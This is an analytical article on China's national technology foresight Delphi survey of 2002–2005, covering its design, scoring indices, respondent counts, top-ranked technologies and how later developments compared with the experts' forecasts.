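# China's National Technology Foresight of 2003–2005 and Its Delphi Survey

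## Why China surveyed its experts in 2002–2005

Between 2002 and 2005, a research centre of China's Ministry of Science and Technology surveyed some 5,200 experts about 483 technologies. It asked, among other things, how important each technology was to the country, how far China lagged behind the leading nations in it, and when it might come into use. The government was preparing plans for 2006–2010 and 2006–2020, and the ministry wanted to use the answers as a guide to which technologies those plans should favour.

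### Foresight and the Delphi method

Technology foresight is an organised attempt to judge which technologies will matter in the next 10 to 20 years, so as to set research priorities. *技术预见及其国际比较* (Wang, 2014) quotes a fuller definition from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which describes foresight as a systematic exploration of the long-term future of science, technology, the economy and society. Its aim is to identify the general-purpose technologies and research areas likely to bring the greatest economic, environmental and social benefit.

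Wang traces the practice to the United States in the 1950s, where the government gathered technical experts to discuss future developments. It was then called technology forecasting, a name still in use. Shi, Chu and Wang (2023), in *主要发达国家和地区技术趋势预测及启示*, define forecasting as an advance estimate of the goals of scientific and technical development, the possible routes to them and the resources they need, which is close to what others call foresight. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ran a separate survey from 2003, distinguished the two. *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo, 2006) reports the academy's view that foresight gets better results because it starts from future needs and prepares the capabilities to meet them. The ministry used the terms more loosely. Its own series of exercises uses the word for forecasting in Chinese, but its researchers usually write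 "foresight" in English, so the same exercise appears in the literature under both names.

The ministry's researchers used the Delphi method, which gives the same experts the same questionnaire at least twice and shows them the group's earlier answers before they answer again. An expert who first estimated that a technology was fifteen years away, and then learns that most colleagues said eight, can revise the estimate towards theirs or keep it. Answers usually converge in the second round, and the organisers treat the result as the group's considered judgement.

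The result of a Delphi survey is still a judgement. In *Technology Planning in Major Asian Countries*, a review of the Chinese surveys for an Australian government working group, Johnston (2005) noted that experts can be wrong and that respondents can, with minor exceptions, answer only the questions on the form. If the organisers leave out a critical question, further rounds of the survey will not add it.

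China modelled its survey on Japan's, which has been held about every five years since 1971. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the Japanese surveys since the fifth. According to its *第11回科学技術予測調査について* (2019), the eleventh covered 702 topics and drew on about 5,300 experts. Tsujino and Yokoo, who wrote their account of the Chinese work for NISTEP's quarterly review, noted that both countries' surveys used two rounds to reach a consensus, with similar categories of question and similar ways of evaluating the answers. They also noted that the Chinese survey singled out breakthroughs likely to happen in China, whereas the Japanese one did not consider the outlook for Japan alone.

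Japan's record gave China some reason to copy its approach. Wang cites a 1994 Japanese check which found that 64 per cent of earlier predictions had come true wholly or in part. That is a respectable share, although it counts partial successes as well as full ones.

### The ministry, its research centre and the two plans

The Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the survey, and its own institute, the National Research Center for Science and Technology for Development, carried it out. Four of the centre's researchers described the early results for foreign readers in *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2004). The centre's successor, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), has run the later national exercises. Despite its name, CASTED belongs to the ministry and is separate from the Chinese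 Academy of Sciences, a far larger research organisation that reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet.

In 2001 a special plan for science, technology and education called for more research on technology foresight and fuller use of academicians as advisers on major decisions. *History of S&T Foresight in China* (Yuan, 2022), a set of slides by a CASTED researcher, begins its account of the 2000s with this call. The ministry began work in 2002.

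Of the two plans the survey was to serve, the 11th Five-Year Plan belonged to the regular cycle and covered 2006–2010. The other was a longer and rarer document, the National Guidelines for the Medium- and Long-term Plan for Science and Technology Development, which the government announced in February 2006 and which set the direction for fifteen years. Its targets for 2020, as Tsujino and Yokoo list them, give an idea of the ambition:

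- research and development spending of at least 2.5 per cent of GDP
- at least 60 per cent of economic growth to come from science and technology
- dependence on foreign technology of 30 per cent or lower
- fifth place in the world in patents and in citations of scientific papers

The third target is the most relevant to foresight. A country that wants to buy less technology abroad has to choose which technologies to develop at home, because it cannot develop them all. In Johnston's general account of this choice, a country can wait until a technology reaches the market and buy it at the seller's price, without acquiring the knowledge behind it. Or it can invest early, when nobody can confidently predict the commercial outcome, in the hope of shaping the technology and later setting the price. An early investor badly needs to know where technology is heading. Rich market economies can leave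 much of the guessing to private firms. An industrialising country has less money and a thinner industrial base, so a wrong guess does it more harm.

The official purpose followed from this. The survey was to "clarify major technologies for China's socioeconomic development", in the translation that Tsujino and Yokoo give, so that both plans could adopt them. The work went through three stages:

1. The researchers analysed China's social and economic needs alongside trends in science and technology, chose the topics and designed the questionnaire.
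2. They ran the Delphi survey in two rounds and analysed the answers.
3. They selected key technologies, meaning technologies (often clusters of several topics) that deserved national priority, and wrote the reports.

The whole sequence took 21 months for the first three fields. The needs analysis covered ten aspects of China's situation, including industrial structure, agriculture, urbanisation, the pressure of international trade and national security. The researchers started with these needs rather than a list of exciting science, so the needs helped determine which technologies the experts saw.

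How much the planners then used the answers is a separate question. Johnston warned that a Delphi result does not lead directly to a decision by government or industry to invest, and recommended checking the results against actual research spending.

### When the survey took place

Sources date the work variously to 2002–2005, 2003–2005, 2003–2006 and 2002–2003, mostly because the ministry worked in batches. According to Tsujino and Yokoo, the ministry ran one survey on information and communications, biotechnology and life science, and new materials from 2002 to 2004, and a second on energy, resources and environment, and advanced manufacturing in 2004–2005. In the autumn of 2005 it started on agriculture, public safety, and population and health.

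The 483 topics come from the first two batches, which cover 2002–2005. Authors who count all three batches give different figures. Li (2010), in *National technology roadmapping of China*, gives nine fields and the dates 2003–2006. Yuan also gives nine fields, with 794 technologies, but ends the exercise in 2005, which is hard to reconcile with a third batch that began only that autumn. If both totals are right, the last three fields added 311 topics. Neither Li nor Yuan explains the 2003 start date, but they may be counting from the questionnaires rather than the preparation months before them.

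Mu (2017) gives the shortest version in *Foresight for Policymaking*, a presentation by the head of an innovation centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mu dates the ministry's exercise to 2002–2003 and gives it a title that mentions only "high and emerging technology", so the entry probably covers just the first batch. In the same list, Mu dates the Academy's own survey to 2003–2005, so a reference to a Chinese "technology foresight of 2003–2005" could mean either the ministry's exercise or the Academy's.

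### First or fourth?

Tsujino and Yokoo present the work of the ministry and the Academy as a beginning. Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan had held foresight surveys of their own, they write, but nobody had yet carried one out at national level in connection with science and technology planning. Chinese officials count differently. When CASTED started a new exercise in 2013, it called it the fifth. Yuan's slides give the whole official series:

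| Round | Dates | Fields | Technologies | Plan it was to inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1980s | not given | not given | 7th Five-Year Plan (1986–1990) |
| Second | 1992–1995 | 4 | 61 | 9th Five-Year Plan (1996–2000) |
| Third | 1997–1999 | 10 | 220 | 10th Five-Year Plan (2001–2005) |
| Fourth | 2003–2005 | 9 | 794 | 11th Five-Year Plan (2006–2010) and the 2006–2020 plan |
| Fifth | 2013–2015 | 14 | 2,035 | 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020) |
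| Sixth | 2018–2020 | 17 | not given | 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) and the next long-term plan |

(Yuan's slide gives the sixth round's dates as "2018–2000", surely a typo for "2018–2020".) The figures in the technologies column may count different things. The 794 and the 2,035 look like candidates that the experts rated, but the 1992–1995 round was called "key technologies selection", so its 61 could well be the technologies left at the end.

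On this count, the survey of 2002–2005 belongs to the fourth round. Shen (2016) independently reported in Shanghai's *Wenhui Daily* that the fifth round had 2,087 candidate technologies, 2.6 times as many as the fourth. That implies about 800 for the fourth round, which is close to Yuan's 794.

Sources differ on whether to count a first round in the 1980s. Mu's list starts in 1992, which would make the exercise of the early 2000s the ministry's third. Chen (2016), in *10年后，科技与你这样相遇*, reports that the State Science and Technology Commission, the ministry's predecessor, set up a forecasting bureau in the early 1980s to support the five-year plans. Yuan describes a forecast of Chinese science and technology in the year 2000, for which the commission brought in experts. It covered the country's scientific strength, its basic needs, and the structure of its research system. This sounds more like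 a description of a whole research system than a ranking of technologies, which may be why Mu leaves it out. Mu does, however, trace foresight "in broad sense" to the twelve-year science plan of 1956, when more than a thousand scientists chose technologies and set priorities by a method resembling a Delphi survey.

Even Mu's stricter list includes two national exercises before 2002, and Yuan links both to five-year plans, so the claim of a national "first" does not hold as stated. Tsujino and Yokoo may have meant surveys on the Japanese model, but Yuan does not describe the methods used in the 1990s rounds, so it is also uncertain whether this was "the first national Delphi survey". It was the fourth round in the official series, and the first that Yuan connects with a long-term plan as well as a five-year one.

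More importantly, Mu says that before 2012, foresight in China had no systematic and direct arrangement for supporting policy. Mu is from the Academy, whose survey rivalled the ministry's, and was discussing the Academy's own influence. But even Yuan, who works for the institute that runs the official series, claims only that each round was "providing reference" for a plan. Both can be right, since the ministry could design a survey for the planners and deliver it on time while the planners were free to ignore it.

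### The rounds since 2005

No numbered round preceded the 12th Five-Year Plan of 2011–2015. The series was much larger when it resumed in 2013. By Shen's account, about 31,000 experts took part, and CASTED cut the 2,087 candidates to 280 key technologies in 14 fields, then chose 100 of these as nationally important. The 31,000 may overstate the number of people, because Chen counts participations, and an expert who answered in both rounds of the survey could be counted twice.

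The sixth round again covered more fields. According to SHINE's *Planning for the technology of the future* (2019), the president of CASTED said in May 2019 that the round looked five to fifteen years ahead in 17 fields and that its results would appear soon. It also had more political support. Yuan describes a leading group under the ministry that included the planning commission, the finance ministry, both national academies and most of the departments that would have to act on the results.

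It is unclear whether a seventh round followed. In September 2026, the ministry set out its priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), including integrated circuits, artificial intelligence, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces. According to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026), research spending had by then reached 2.8 per cent of GDP, above the 2006 plan's target for 2020.

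Other bodies also publish foresight studies. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation ran a two-round Delphi survey looking ahead to 2040. According to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (2024), it started with more than 900 candidate technologies in 11 fields and ended with 110 core ones. Since 2022 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China has issued a yearly list of disruptive technologies. Xinhua's *Disruptive technologies expected to nurture innovation directions* (2026) reports that the 2026 list has 40 entries, chosen partly for recent breakthroughs.

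## How the survey was designed, run and scored

### Fields and topics

The researchers divided the work of 2002–2005 into two surveys of three fields each. They grouped the topics in each field into sub-fields, 42 in all, and asked the experts to rate each topic separately. Tsujino and Yokoo give the full division:

| Survey | Field | Topics | Sub-fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2002–2004) | Information and communications | 75 | computers; computer networks and information security; communications; software; integrated circuits; video and audio |
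| First | Biotechnology and life science | 83 | agricultural biotechnology; life science; industry and environment; medicine |
| First | New materials | 64 | high-performance structural materials; new functional materials; electronic information materials; nanomaterials |
| Second (2004–2005) | Energy | 83 | coal; oil and gas; electric power; nuclear; renewables; hydrogen and other new energies; energy conservation in buildings; in industry; in transport |
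| Second | Resources and environment | 100 | ecology and environment; solid minerals; oil and gas resources; land; oceans; water |
| Second | Advanced manufacturing | 78 | manufacturing models; digital engineering for equipment; process automation; digital design; environmentally friendly manufacturing; micro- and nano-manufacturing; energy equipment; transport equipment; process manufacturing; agricultural equipment; environmental protection equipment; household appliances; marine engineering |

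The fields overlap. Oil and gas come under both energy and resources, and advanced manufacturing includes a chip-making topic that could have gone under integrated circuits. A field's share of the high scores therefore depends partly on where the researchers put each topic.

The first survey covered the 10 years to 2015, and the second covered the 15 years to 2020. The second horizon was longer because energy and resources change slowly, according to *Designing Taiwanese Technology Foresight Operation Process based on the Technology Foresight Experience* (Wu, 2007), a master's thesis that draws on the original Chinese reports.

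### How the researchers chose the topics

A central group of about 20 people ran the project, set the standards for the questionnaire and processed the answers. The Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences organised a separate group to study national needs. Each field had its own research group of specialists, managers and company experts, with about 10 members in the first survey and 15 to 20 in the second. According to Wu, the field groups proposed the topics and recommended the experts who would rate them. The central group had to approve both lists.

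The selection was based on ten national needs, including trade, security, high-tech industry, population and health, the sustainable use of resources, the mix of energy sources and the environment.

For the first survey, they collected candidate topics through questionnaires and at more than 40 seminars. Johnston mentions more than 1,000 experts at this stage. Wu's figure of 1,000 counts attendances, so an expert who went to three seminars would count three times. The resulting list had 222 topics, according to Yang and colleagues, who worked on the survey. Johnston gives 218, but Johnston's figures of 261 for the second survey and 483 for both imply 222.

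Between June and October 2004, the groups for the second survey gathered some 500 candidate topics and cut them to 261 in two rounds of meetings. Each remaining topic had a note of 500 to 800 Chinese characters that described the technology, its main technical parameters and its state in China and abroad, and explained why China needed to develop it. Wu says the notes were meant to make the topics easier to understand. If respondents had the notes when they answered, reading an argument for each technology just before judging its importance could have raised the scores.

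### What the questionnaire asked

Wu and Tsujino and Yokoo count 17 questions, and Johnston counts 16. They covered:

- the expert's own familiarity with the topic
- its importance to China
- when it would be realised, and China's prospects of obtaining intellectual property rights in it
- China's technical level compared with the leading countries, and the strength of its research base
- the effect on high-tech industry, traditional industry, international competitiveness, the environment and resources, and quality of life
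- the prospects for industrialising it, and the cost
- whether China should develop it alone, develop it with foreign partners or import it, and what the government should do to help

The experts also answered a question about national security, but the researchers left those results out of their reports. This may be why Johnston, who worked from an English summary of the project, counted one question fewer. The planners may have cared a great deal about national security, so a technology with military uses could have mattered more to them than its published scores reflect.

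The researchers added some open questions to the first round of the second survey, such as which technologies would be crucial to solving China's energy problems over the next 15 years. These let respondents name something the organisers had missed. The list had 261 topics both before the first round and in the final results, so the answers do not seem to have lengthened it.

### How many experts answered

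Published figures for the survey's size look inconsistent, mainly because they are counts of different things. Gong and Cheng (2010) give the latest figure, about 1,000 second-round respondents, in *China's technology foresight*.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,300 | Yang and colleagues; Wu | experts invited to the first survey |
| More than 600 | Wu | experts who took part in the first survey |
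| 46.8% | Yang and colleagues | response in the second round of the first survey |
| 488, then 475 | Wu | respondents in the two rounds of the second survey |
| 929 | Tsujino and Yokoo | second-round respondents in all six fields |
| About 1,000 | Gong and Cheng | second-round respondents in all six fields |
| 5,200, of whom 38% replied | Johnston | described as experts, but probably questionnaires |

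The second survey is straightforward. Its two rounds ran from November 2004 to January 2005, and 475 experts answered the second.

The number of respondents to the first survey is less certain. If 929 people answered the second round across all six fields, and 475 of them belonged to the second survey, then 454 belonged to the first. But 46.8 per cent of 1,300 is about 608, which matches Wu's "more than 600". Perhaps some 600 experts took part in at least one round and only 454 in the second, in which case the 46.8 per cent covers both rounds. The number of opinions per topic gives some support to the lower figure. In the second survey, an average of 107 experts rated each topic, about two-thirds of the average panel for a field. The first survey averaged 110 opinions per topic, which at the same response rate implies about 490 respondents, closer to 454 than to 608.

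Johnston's figure of 5,200 is probably the number of questionnaires sent out, not the number of experts. Wu describes networks of more than 1,000 experts for the first survey and more than 1,500 for the second, which together make perhaps half of Johnston's figure. Two questionnaires for each expert would come to a little over 5,000. The number of replies also fits. There were 929 in the second rounds, 488 in the first round of the second survey and perhaps 600 in the first round of the first survey, which makes about 2,000, or 39 per cent of 5,200. Johnston's figure may also have been provisional, because it dates from January 2005, when the last round was ending.

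If this reconstruction is right, the researchers sent the second questionnaire to everyone on their lists, including people who had ignored the first, so some of the final answers would have come from experts who had no earlier estimate to revise. Japan limited its survey to people who had agreed in advance to take part, and sent the second questionnaire only to those who had answered the first, according to NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005). Of the 4,219 people who received the first questionnaire, 2,239 (53 per cent) completed both rounds. The second round narrowed the range of estimated dates by about a third.

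In the second survey, the Chinese respondents were split fairly evenly between universities (34 per cent), companies (32 per cent) and research institutes (27 per cent), with another 3 per cent in government. In the Japanese survey of the same period, 45 per cent came from universities and 27 per cent from companies.

### The importance index

Neither Johnston nor Tsujino and Yokoo print the Chinese formula for the importance index. The best guide is the Japanese one, since China took its method from Japan. Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*, set it out as follows:

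Importance = (100 × "high" answers + 50 × "medium" answers + 25 × "low" answers) ÷ all answers

In the Japanese formula, an answer of "unnecessary" counts as zero, and a topic scores 100 if everyone chooses "high". The formula has weights for only four answers, so the Chinese researchers cannot have copied it exactly if Johnston is right that their question had a five-point scale.

With the Japanese weights, a topic needs at least 80 per cent "high" answers to score 90. The index also hides disagreement. A topic scores 50 whether every expert calls it "medium" or half call it "high" and half "unnecessary".

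Small differences between scores mean little. If 107 experts rate a topic, and 80 per cent choose "high" and the rest "medium", the topic scores 90. The standard error of that score would be about 2 points if the experts were a random sample. They were picked by recommendation, so the real uncertainty could well be larger.

### The economic index

The economic index combines the answers to three questions: the prospects for industrialisation (E), the effect on international competitiveness (C), and the cost of industrialisation. Johnston writes the cost as 100 − M, so a high M means a cheap technology. The formula appears in Johnston's report as "(E-index + C-index) /100 – M-index", without brackets around the last part. Taken literally, this divides by 100 and then subtracts M, which gives a negative number for almost any topic. The sensible reading is:

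Economic index = (E + C) ÷ (100 − M)

This makes the index a ratio of benefit to cost. Yang and colleagues describe the "Ecoindex" as a composite calculated from single indices, and Tsujino and Yokoo list the same three components. Both descriptions are consistent with a ratio but don't prove that the index is one.

Take two invented topics. Topic A has excellent prospects but is expensive, and topic B is more modest but cheaper:

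| | E | C | M | Cost (100 − M) | Economic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 80 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 |
| Topic B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 120 ÷ 40 = 3.0 |

Topic B wins because it is cheap. If the researchers had averaged E, C and M, topic A would have won by 63 to 60. A ratio is also very sensitive to changes in the cost score when that score is low. A fall from 20 to 10 doubles the index, while a fall from 60 to 50 raises it by only a fifth.

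### Important topics and profitable ones

The two indices produced very different rankings. Johnston took the ten topics with the highest economic scores in each field and counted how many were also among the 100 most important topics overall. In information and communications, only four of the ten were. The last column of the table below shows the number expected for ten topics picked at random from the field.

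| Field | Topics | In the 100 most important | Of the ten best economic scores, in the 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 75 | 26 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Biotechnology and life science | 83 | 22 | 5 | 2.7 |
| New materials | 64 | 11 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Energy | 83 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Resources and environment | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 78 | 16 | 1 | 2.1 |
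| All | 483 | 100 | 15 | 12.5 |

The overlap is barely larger than chance would produce, so an information technology with one of the best economic scores was hardly more likely than the others to be among those the experts thought most important.

The wording of the questions partly explains this. The experts rated "importance to China" without any stated criteria, so they could consider security, health or scientific prestige. Only the economic index included cost. In energy, natural lighting and energy-saving building design had the best economic scores, but the experts rated deepwater oil and gas exploration as the most important topic.

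Yang and colleagues found that topics with a large effect on traditional industry tended to have high economic scores. Tsujino and Yokoo report that topics that would promote high-tech industry could score high or low. The Chinese researchers concluded that the country would depend on its existing industries for another 5 to 10 years and had to speed up innovation in them.

### Different fields, different judges

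The main weakness of the survey is that each field had its own respondents, so information specialists rated information topics and energy specialists rated energy topics. A list of the 100 most important topics across all six fields therefore combines scores from six different groups, some of which may have been more generous than others. NISTEP warned of the same problem in Japan, and added that earlier surveys had shown that experts tend to rate their own field highly.

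This could easily matter for the Chinese scores, because the average importance index varied by only about six points between fields, from 69.2 in energy to 75.4 in information technology, according to Wu. Johnston found the topics in information and manufacturing quite precisely defined, but those in energy, and especially in resources and environment, rather vague. An expert asked about "drinking water security technology" is judging a whole social need rather than a product such as a particular type of processor.

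NISTEP tested how much the bias mattered in Japan's eighth survey. It asked specialists, and then experts from other fields, to rate the effects of 130 areas of technology. The specialists usually gave higher scores. NISTEP then adjusted the results by weighting the specialists' ratings two-thirds and the outsiders' one-third. Of the 64 areas originally ranked highest, 54 stayed in the top group.

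This is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment was mild. When NISTEP drew up separate lists of top areas from each group's answers, the specialists' list had 62 areas and the outsiders' had 56, with only 39 on both. Space, ocean and Earth science depended heavily on support from their own specialists, while several information and communications areas made the list only on the outsiders' votes. If Chinese experts behaved similarly, the high scores for information technology were not just the result of specialists promoting their own field.

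Neither Johnston nor Wu reports such a test in China. The researchers asked how familiar each expert was with each topic, so they could have compared the experts most familiar with a topic with other respondents in the same field, but this would not have shown what energy experts thought of information technology. Rankings within a field are safer than rankings across fields, because the same panel rated all the topics in its field.

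## What the experts ranked highest, and where information technology stood

### The top of the ranking

Information technology came out well ahead of the other five fields. Of the 100 topics with the highest importance scores, Johnston counts 26 in information and communications, or 35 per cent of the topics in that field. Energy has 5, or 6 per cent of its topics. The lead of information technology grows towards the top of the ranking:

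| Field | In the top 100 | Share of the field's topics | In the top 30 | Scoring above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 26 | 35% | 15 | 10 |
| Biotechnology and life science | 22 | 27% | 7 | 3 |
| Resources and environment | 20 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 16 | 21% | 6 | 2 |
| New materials | 11 | 17% | 2 | 2 |
| Energy | 5 | 6% | 1 | 0 |

(The top-30 column adds up to 31, as it does in Johnston's report, so either two topics tied for the last place or one of the counts is wrong.)

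Some of this lead may come from a panel that scored generously, since a difference of a few points in the average can put many topics above a high threshold. Resources and environment shows the opposite pattern, with 20 topics in the top 100 but none in the first 38 places and six between 39th and 49th.

The ten information topics that scored above 90 were:

| Overall rank | Topic | Importance index |
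|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information security | 97.3 |
| 2 | Network security | 96.5 |
| 3 | Supercomputer system design | 95.4 |
| 4 | Next-generation network architecture | 93.9 |
| 7 | Chinese-language information processing | 93.5 |
| 8 | Operating system for networked computing | 92.9 |
| 9 | New and widely used integrated circuits | 92.4 |
| 10 | 64-bit high-performance general-purpose processors | 92.3 |
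| 13 | Embedded microprocessors (chips built into other products) | 92.0 |
| 15 | System-on-a-chip design and the reuse of ready-made circuit designs | 90.8 |

The other seven were cheap high-performance steel (93.7), rapid tests for major infectious diseases (93.6), treatment of environmental pollutants (92.3), water-saving farm equipment (92.1), human functional genomics (91.0), light alloys (90.5) and equipment for deepwater oil and gas (90.2). The 2003 SARS epidemic occurred during the first survey and may have raised the score for disease tests. Each score has an error of about two points, so the order among the topics at 92 and 93 means little.

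Four of the ten information topics are about chips, and American companies were already selling 64-bit processors when the Chinese experts rated the topics. The technologies rated important to China were often ones that other countries had and China lacked. Johnston found the same emphasis on semiconductors and software in India. Japan and Korea treated both as mature technologies in which further investment would bring diminishing returns. They were more interested in applying information technology to health care and the environment.

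The experts ranked new integrated circuits, embedded microprocessors and system-on-a-chip design as the top three topics for their effect on high-tech industry. All three were also in the top five for traditional industry, where cheap high-performance steel came first. No information technology topic made the top ten for the environment or for quality of life.

The two security topics ranked first and second in importance, but neither made the top ten for high-tech or traditional industry. The experts thought information security had good prospects for early commercialisation and export, but national security is a likelier reason for its high rank. The question on national security was the only one whose answers the researchers did not publish.

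Yang and colleagues report a significant correlation between a "Techindex" and the economic index in the first three fields. Johnston found that the overlap between importance and economic benefit was close to random. These findings may not conflict, because the Techindex combines several scores and so differs from the importance index. Johnston's overlap was also somewhat above chance in these three fields taken together, and below it in the other three. There may be a weak link in the high-tech fields and none elsewhere.

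### How far behind the experts placed China

The respondents put China ahead of the world on only one of the 483 topics, Chinese-language information processing. They put it level with the leading countries on 20 topics, up to five years behind on about 88 per cent, and 6 to 10 years behind on the remaining 39, which were mostly in manufacturing. The "up to five years" category does not distinguish technologies that were almost level from those that were five years behind.

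Tsujino and Yokoo list the same 21 topics, but count Chinese-language processing as level rather than ahead. The other five in information technology were:

- regional networks
- broadband access
- TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for third-generation (3G) mobile phones
- DVD technology based on internet protocols
- the industrial production of high-density video discs

Biotechnology had seven of the 21 topics, including plant genetic engineering and animal cloning. Four of the six in new materials concerned work at the scale of nanometres or single atoms. The two in energy were hydroelectric development and the security of very large power grids. Only Chinese-language processing and the rapid tests for infectious diseases were also among the 17 most important topics.

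The experts rated the strength of China's research base separately from its technical level, and the two did not always match. They judged China to be about five years behind in computers, software and network security, but thought its research was relatively strong in areas including supercomputer design, information security and the operating system for networked computing. Johnston's list of particular weaknesses includes 64-bit processors and the manufacture of chips with features smaller than 45 nanometres. A planner could infer that existing Chinese teams might close some gaps, while others needed new teams.

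About ten years later, the ministry carried out another evaluation, for the 13th Five-Year Plan. According to Mu, it rated China ahead on 195 technologies (17 per cent), level on 355 (31 per cent) and behind on 599 (52 per cent). In the earlier survey, China was ahead or level on 4 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two evaluations covered different technologies and both were Chinese judgements of China. Still, a rise from 4 to 48 per cent is hard to explain by wording alone. The later evaluation concluded that the gap had been narrowing since 2006, although it put China's overall level at 68.4 per cent of the US level.

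### Expected dates and foreign partners

The experts expected most topics in information and biotechnology to be realised by 2012, most of those in materials, energy and resources by 2013, and most of those in manufacturing by 2014. Tsujino and Yokoo explain that realisation meant industrialisation, a stricter test than a working prototype. The dates are surprisingly close together, given that the second survey had a horizon five years longer than the first. In every field, the typical expected date was roughly nine years away.

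The respondents preferred that China do the research itself on 63 per cent of all topics. Information technology was the exception, as they preferred joint research with foreign partners on 59 per cent of its topics. That share was 48 per cent in biotechnology and about 29 per cent across the other four fields combined. The preference for joint research was especially strong for system-on-a-chip design, including chips with features below 100 nanometres.

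Many of the topics the experts thought most important were in the field where they were least inclined to work alone, which was awkward for a government that wanted to depend less on foreign technology. Joint research differs from buying a finished product, and a country can learn a good deal from it, but it requires partners willing to share what they know.

### Intelligent systems

Artificial intelligence was not one of the survey's 42 sub-fields. The high-scoring topic closest to it was Chinese-language information processing, which can mean anything from typing and displaying characters to machine translation. Neither Johnston nor Tsujino and Yokoo explain how much of that range the topic covered.

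The other closely related topic was "new intelligent sensor technology", which the researchers placed under advanced manufacturing. It ranked sixth of 483 topics on the economic index and was one of the few that combined a high economic score with a large effect on high-tech industry. The experts evidently saw a market for it in Chinese factories. An intelligent sensor usually processes some of its own measurements, for instance by correcting errors before it sends a reading, but it is far simpler than a system that reasons or learns.

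Artificial intelligence could nevertheless have been among the 75 information topics. Johnston's account and Tsujino and Yokoo's mention only topics that stood out on some measure, about 20 of the 75 between them, so a topic on machine learning, expert systems or computer vision with a middling score would not appear in either. The published results show only that no topic explicitly about artificial intelligence was among the 17 that scored above 90, or in any of the top tens that Johnston prints. The full list should be in the ministry's *中国技术前瞻报告 2003* (*China's Report of Technology Foresight 2003*), published in January 2004.

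### The Academy's survey

The Chinese Academy of Sciences gave artificial intelligence a more visible place in its own survey, which its Institute of Policy and Management ran from 2003 to 2005. The survey covered 409 topics in information, energy, materials and biology. Information had 150 topics in 12 sub-areas, one of which was "man-machine and artificial intelligence technology". *Technology foresight towards 2020 in China* (Mu, Ren and colleagues, 2008) describes how the researchers started with scenarios of the country's future and worked out what technology it would need. The scenarios portrayed Chinese society in 2020 as globalised, industrialised, urbanised, rich in information, careful to recycle and able to consume more.

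The Academy also measured importance differently. Instead of a single overall judgement, it asked its 975 respondents how much each topic would contribute to economic growth (E), quality of life (L) and national security (S), and gave more weight to the answers of those who knew the topic well. It then combined the three scores:

Overall importance = √(E² + L² + S²)

This formula favours a topic that is outstanding in one respect. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, a topic with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 gets 0.99, while one with 0.5 for all three gets 0.87, although both sets add up to 1.5. A technology valued mainly for defence could therefore rank high. The Academy published only the resulting ranks, so readers cannot tell whether topics next to each other in the ranking had similar scores.

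A companion volume, *Technology Foresight 2005*, contained expert commentaries on the 44 themes that the Academy considered most important. Tsujino and Yokoo matched these themes with the survey results. Twelve were in information technology, and 11 of those ranked in the top 60 of the survey, led by 10-nanometre chip processing in 9th place. The twelfth, speech technology for acquiring knowledge and exchanging information, was the only one from the artificial intelligence sub-area. It ranked 100th or lower, and the experts expected it in 2016.

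The volume also had a commentary on "artificial intelligence resembling a brain", by a researcher at the Academy's Institute of Psychology. The editors placed it under biology, in cognitive and behavioural science, and its topic was not part of the survey. The Academy recognised artificial intelligence as a subject and asked specialists to write about it, but survey respondents did not prioritise the one AI theme that can be traced in the ranking. Other topics in the same sub-area may have ranked higher.

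The two surveys agreed more closely on energy. Only three of the 11 energy themes in the companion volume ranked in the Academy's top 100, and energy also ranked poorly in the ministry's survey. The Academy's survey thus found much the same contrast between information and energy, even though it had different organisers and defined importance differently. However, its ranking could have the same bias if its respondents also rated only their own fields.

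The Academy's experts rated China's technical level much lower than the ministry's respondents did. Their scale counted "leads the world" as 1, "close to world level" as 0.5 and "trails the world" as 0. The best score for any information topic was 0.31, compared with 0.60 in materials. The United States ranked first on all 150 topics, once jointly with Japan. Broadband access, which the ministry's respondents considered level with the leading countries, scored 0.27. If nobody thought that China led, 54 per cent thought it was close and 46 per cent thought it was behind. The wording of the topics may account for part of the difference, because the Academy asked about future broadband technology, expected in 2010.

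### What became of the forecasts

The dates published from the ministry's survey are for whole fields, so the test for any one information topic is whether it existed on an industrial scale by about 2012. Later developments are also worth checking, because the experts rated long-term importance as well as timing.

Supercomputers developed much as the experts had hoped. Chen reported in 2016 that China's Sunway TaihuLight had become the fastest computer in the world, and the first to exceed 100 quadrillion (10<sup>17</sup>) calculations a second. Chen also expected Chinese machines to be ten times faster by 2026. Chinese teams have since published work done on computers of roughly that speed. But by 2025 the country's computing centres had largely stopped entering new machines in the world ranking, so China's rank is no longer a good guide to the computers it has.

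The record on 64-bit processors is mixed. TaihuLight ran on processors designed in China, which shows that Chinese engineers could build one for a specialised machine. But the survey topic was general-purpose processors, which also need advanced manufacturing and a large body of software to be competitive. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* that China still lags in advanced chip manufacturing, has too few domestic core components and depends on others for high-end software. They expect high-end chips to be one of the main tasks of the next ten years. The experts of 2002–2005 correctly identified a weakness that remains after two decades of investment.

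The experts ranked TD-SCDMA fifth of all 483 topics for its effect on high-tech industry. It arrived on time but did not last long. The government licensed it in January 2009, and China Mobile built a national network with it. In December 2013 the government issued licences for fourth-generation networks, somewhat earlier than the 2015 date in the Academy's survey, and China Mobile later began to retire its 3G network. The standard gave Chinese companies experience in designing a mobile system, which may have been worth more to them than the network itself, but the survey had no separate question about that kind of benefit.

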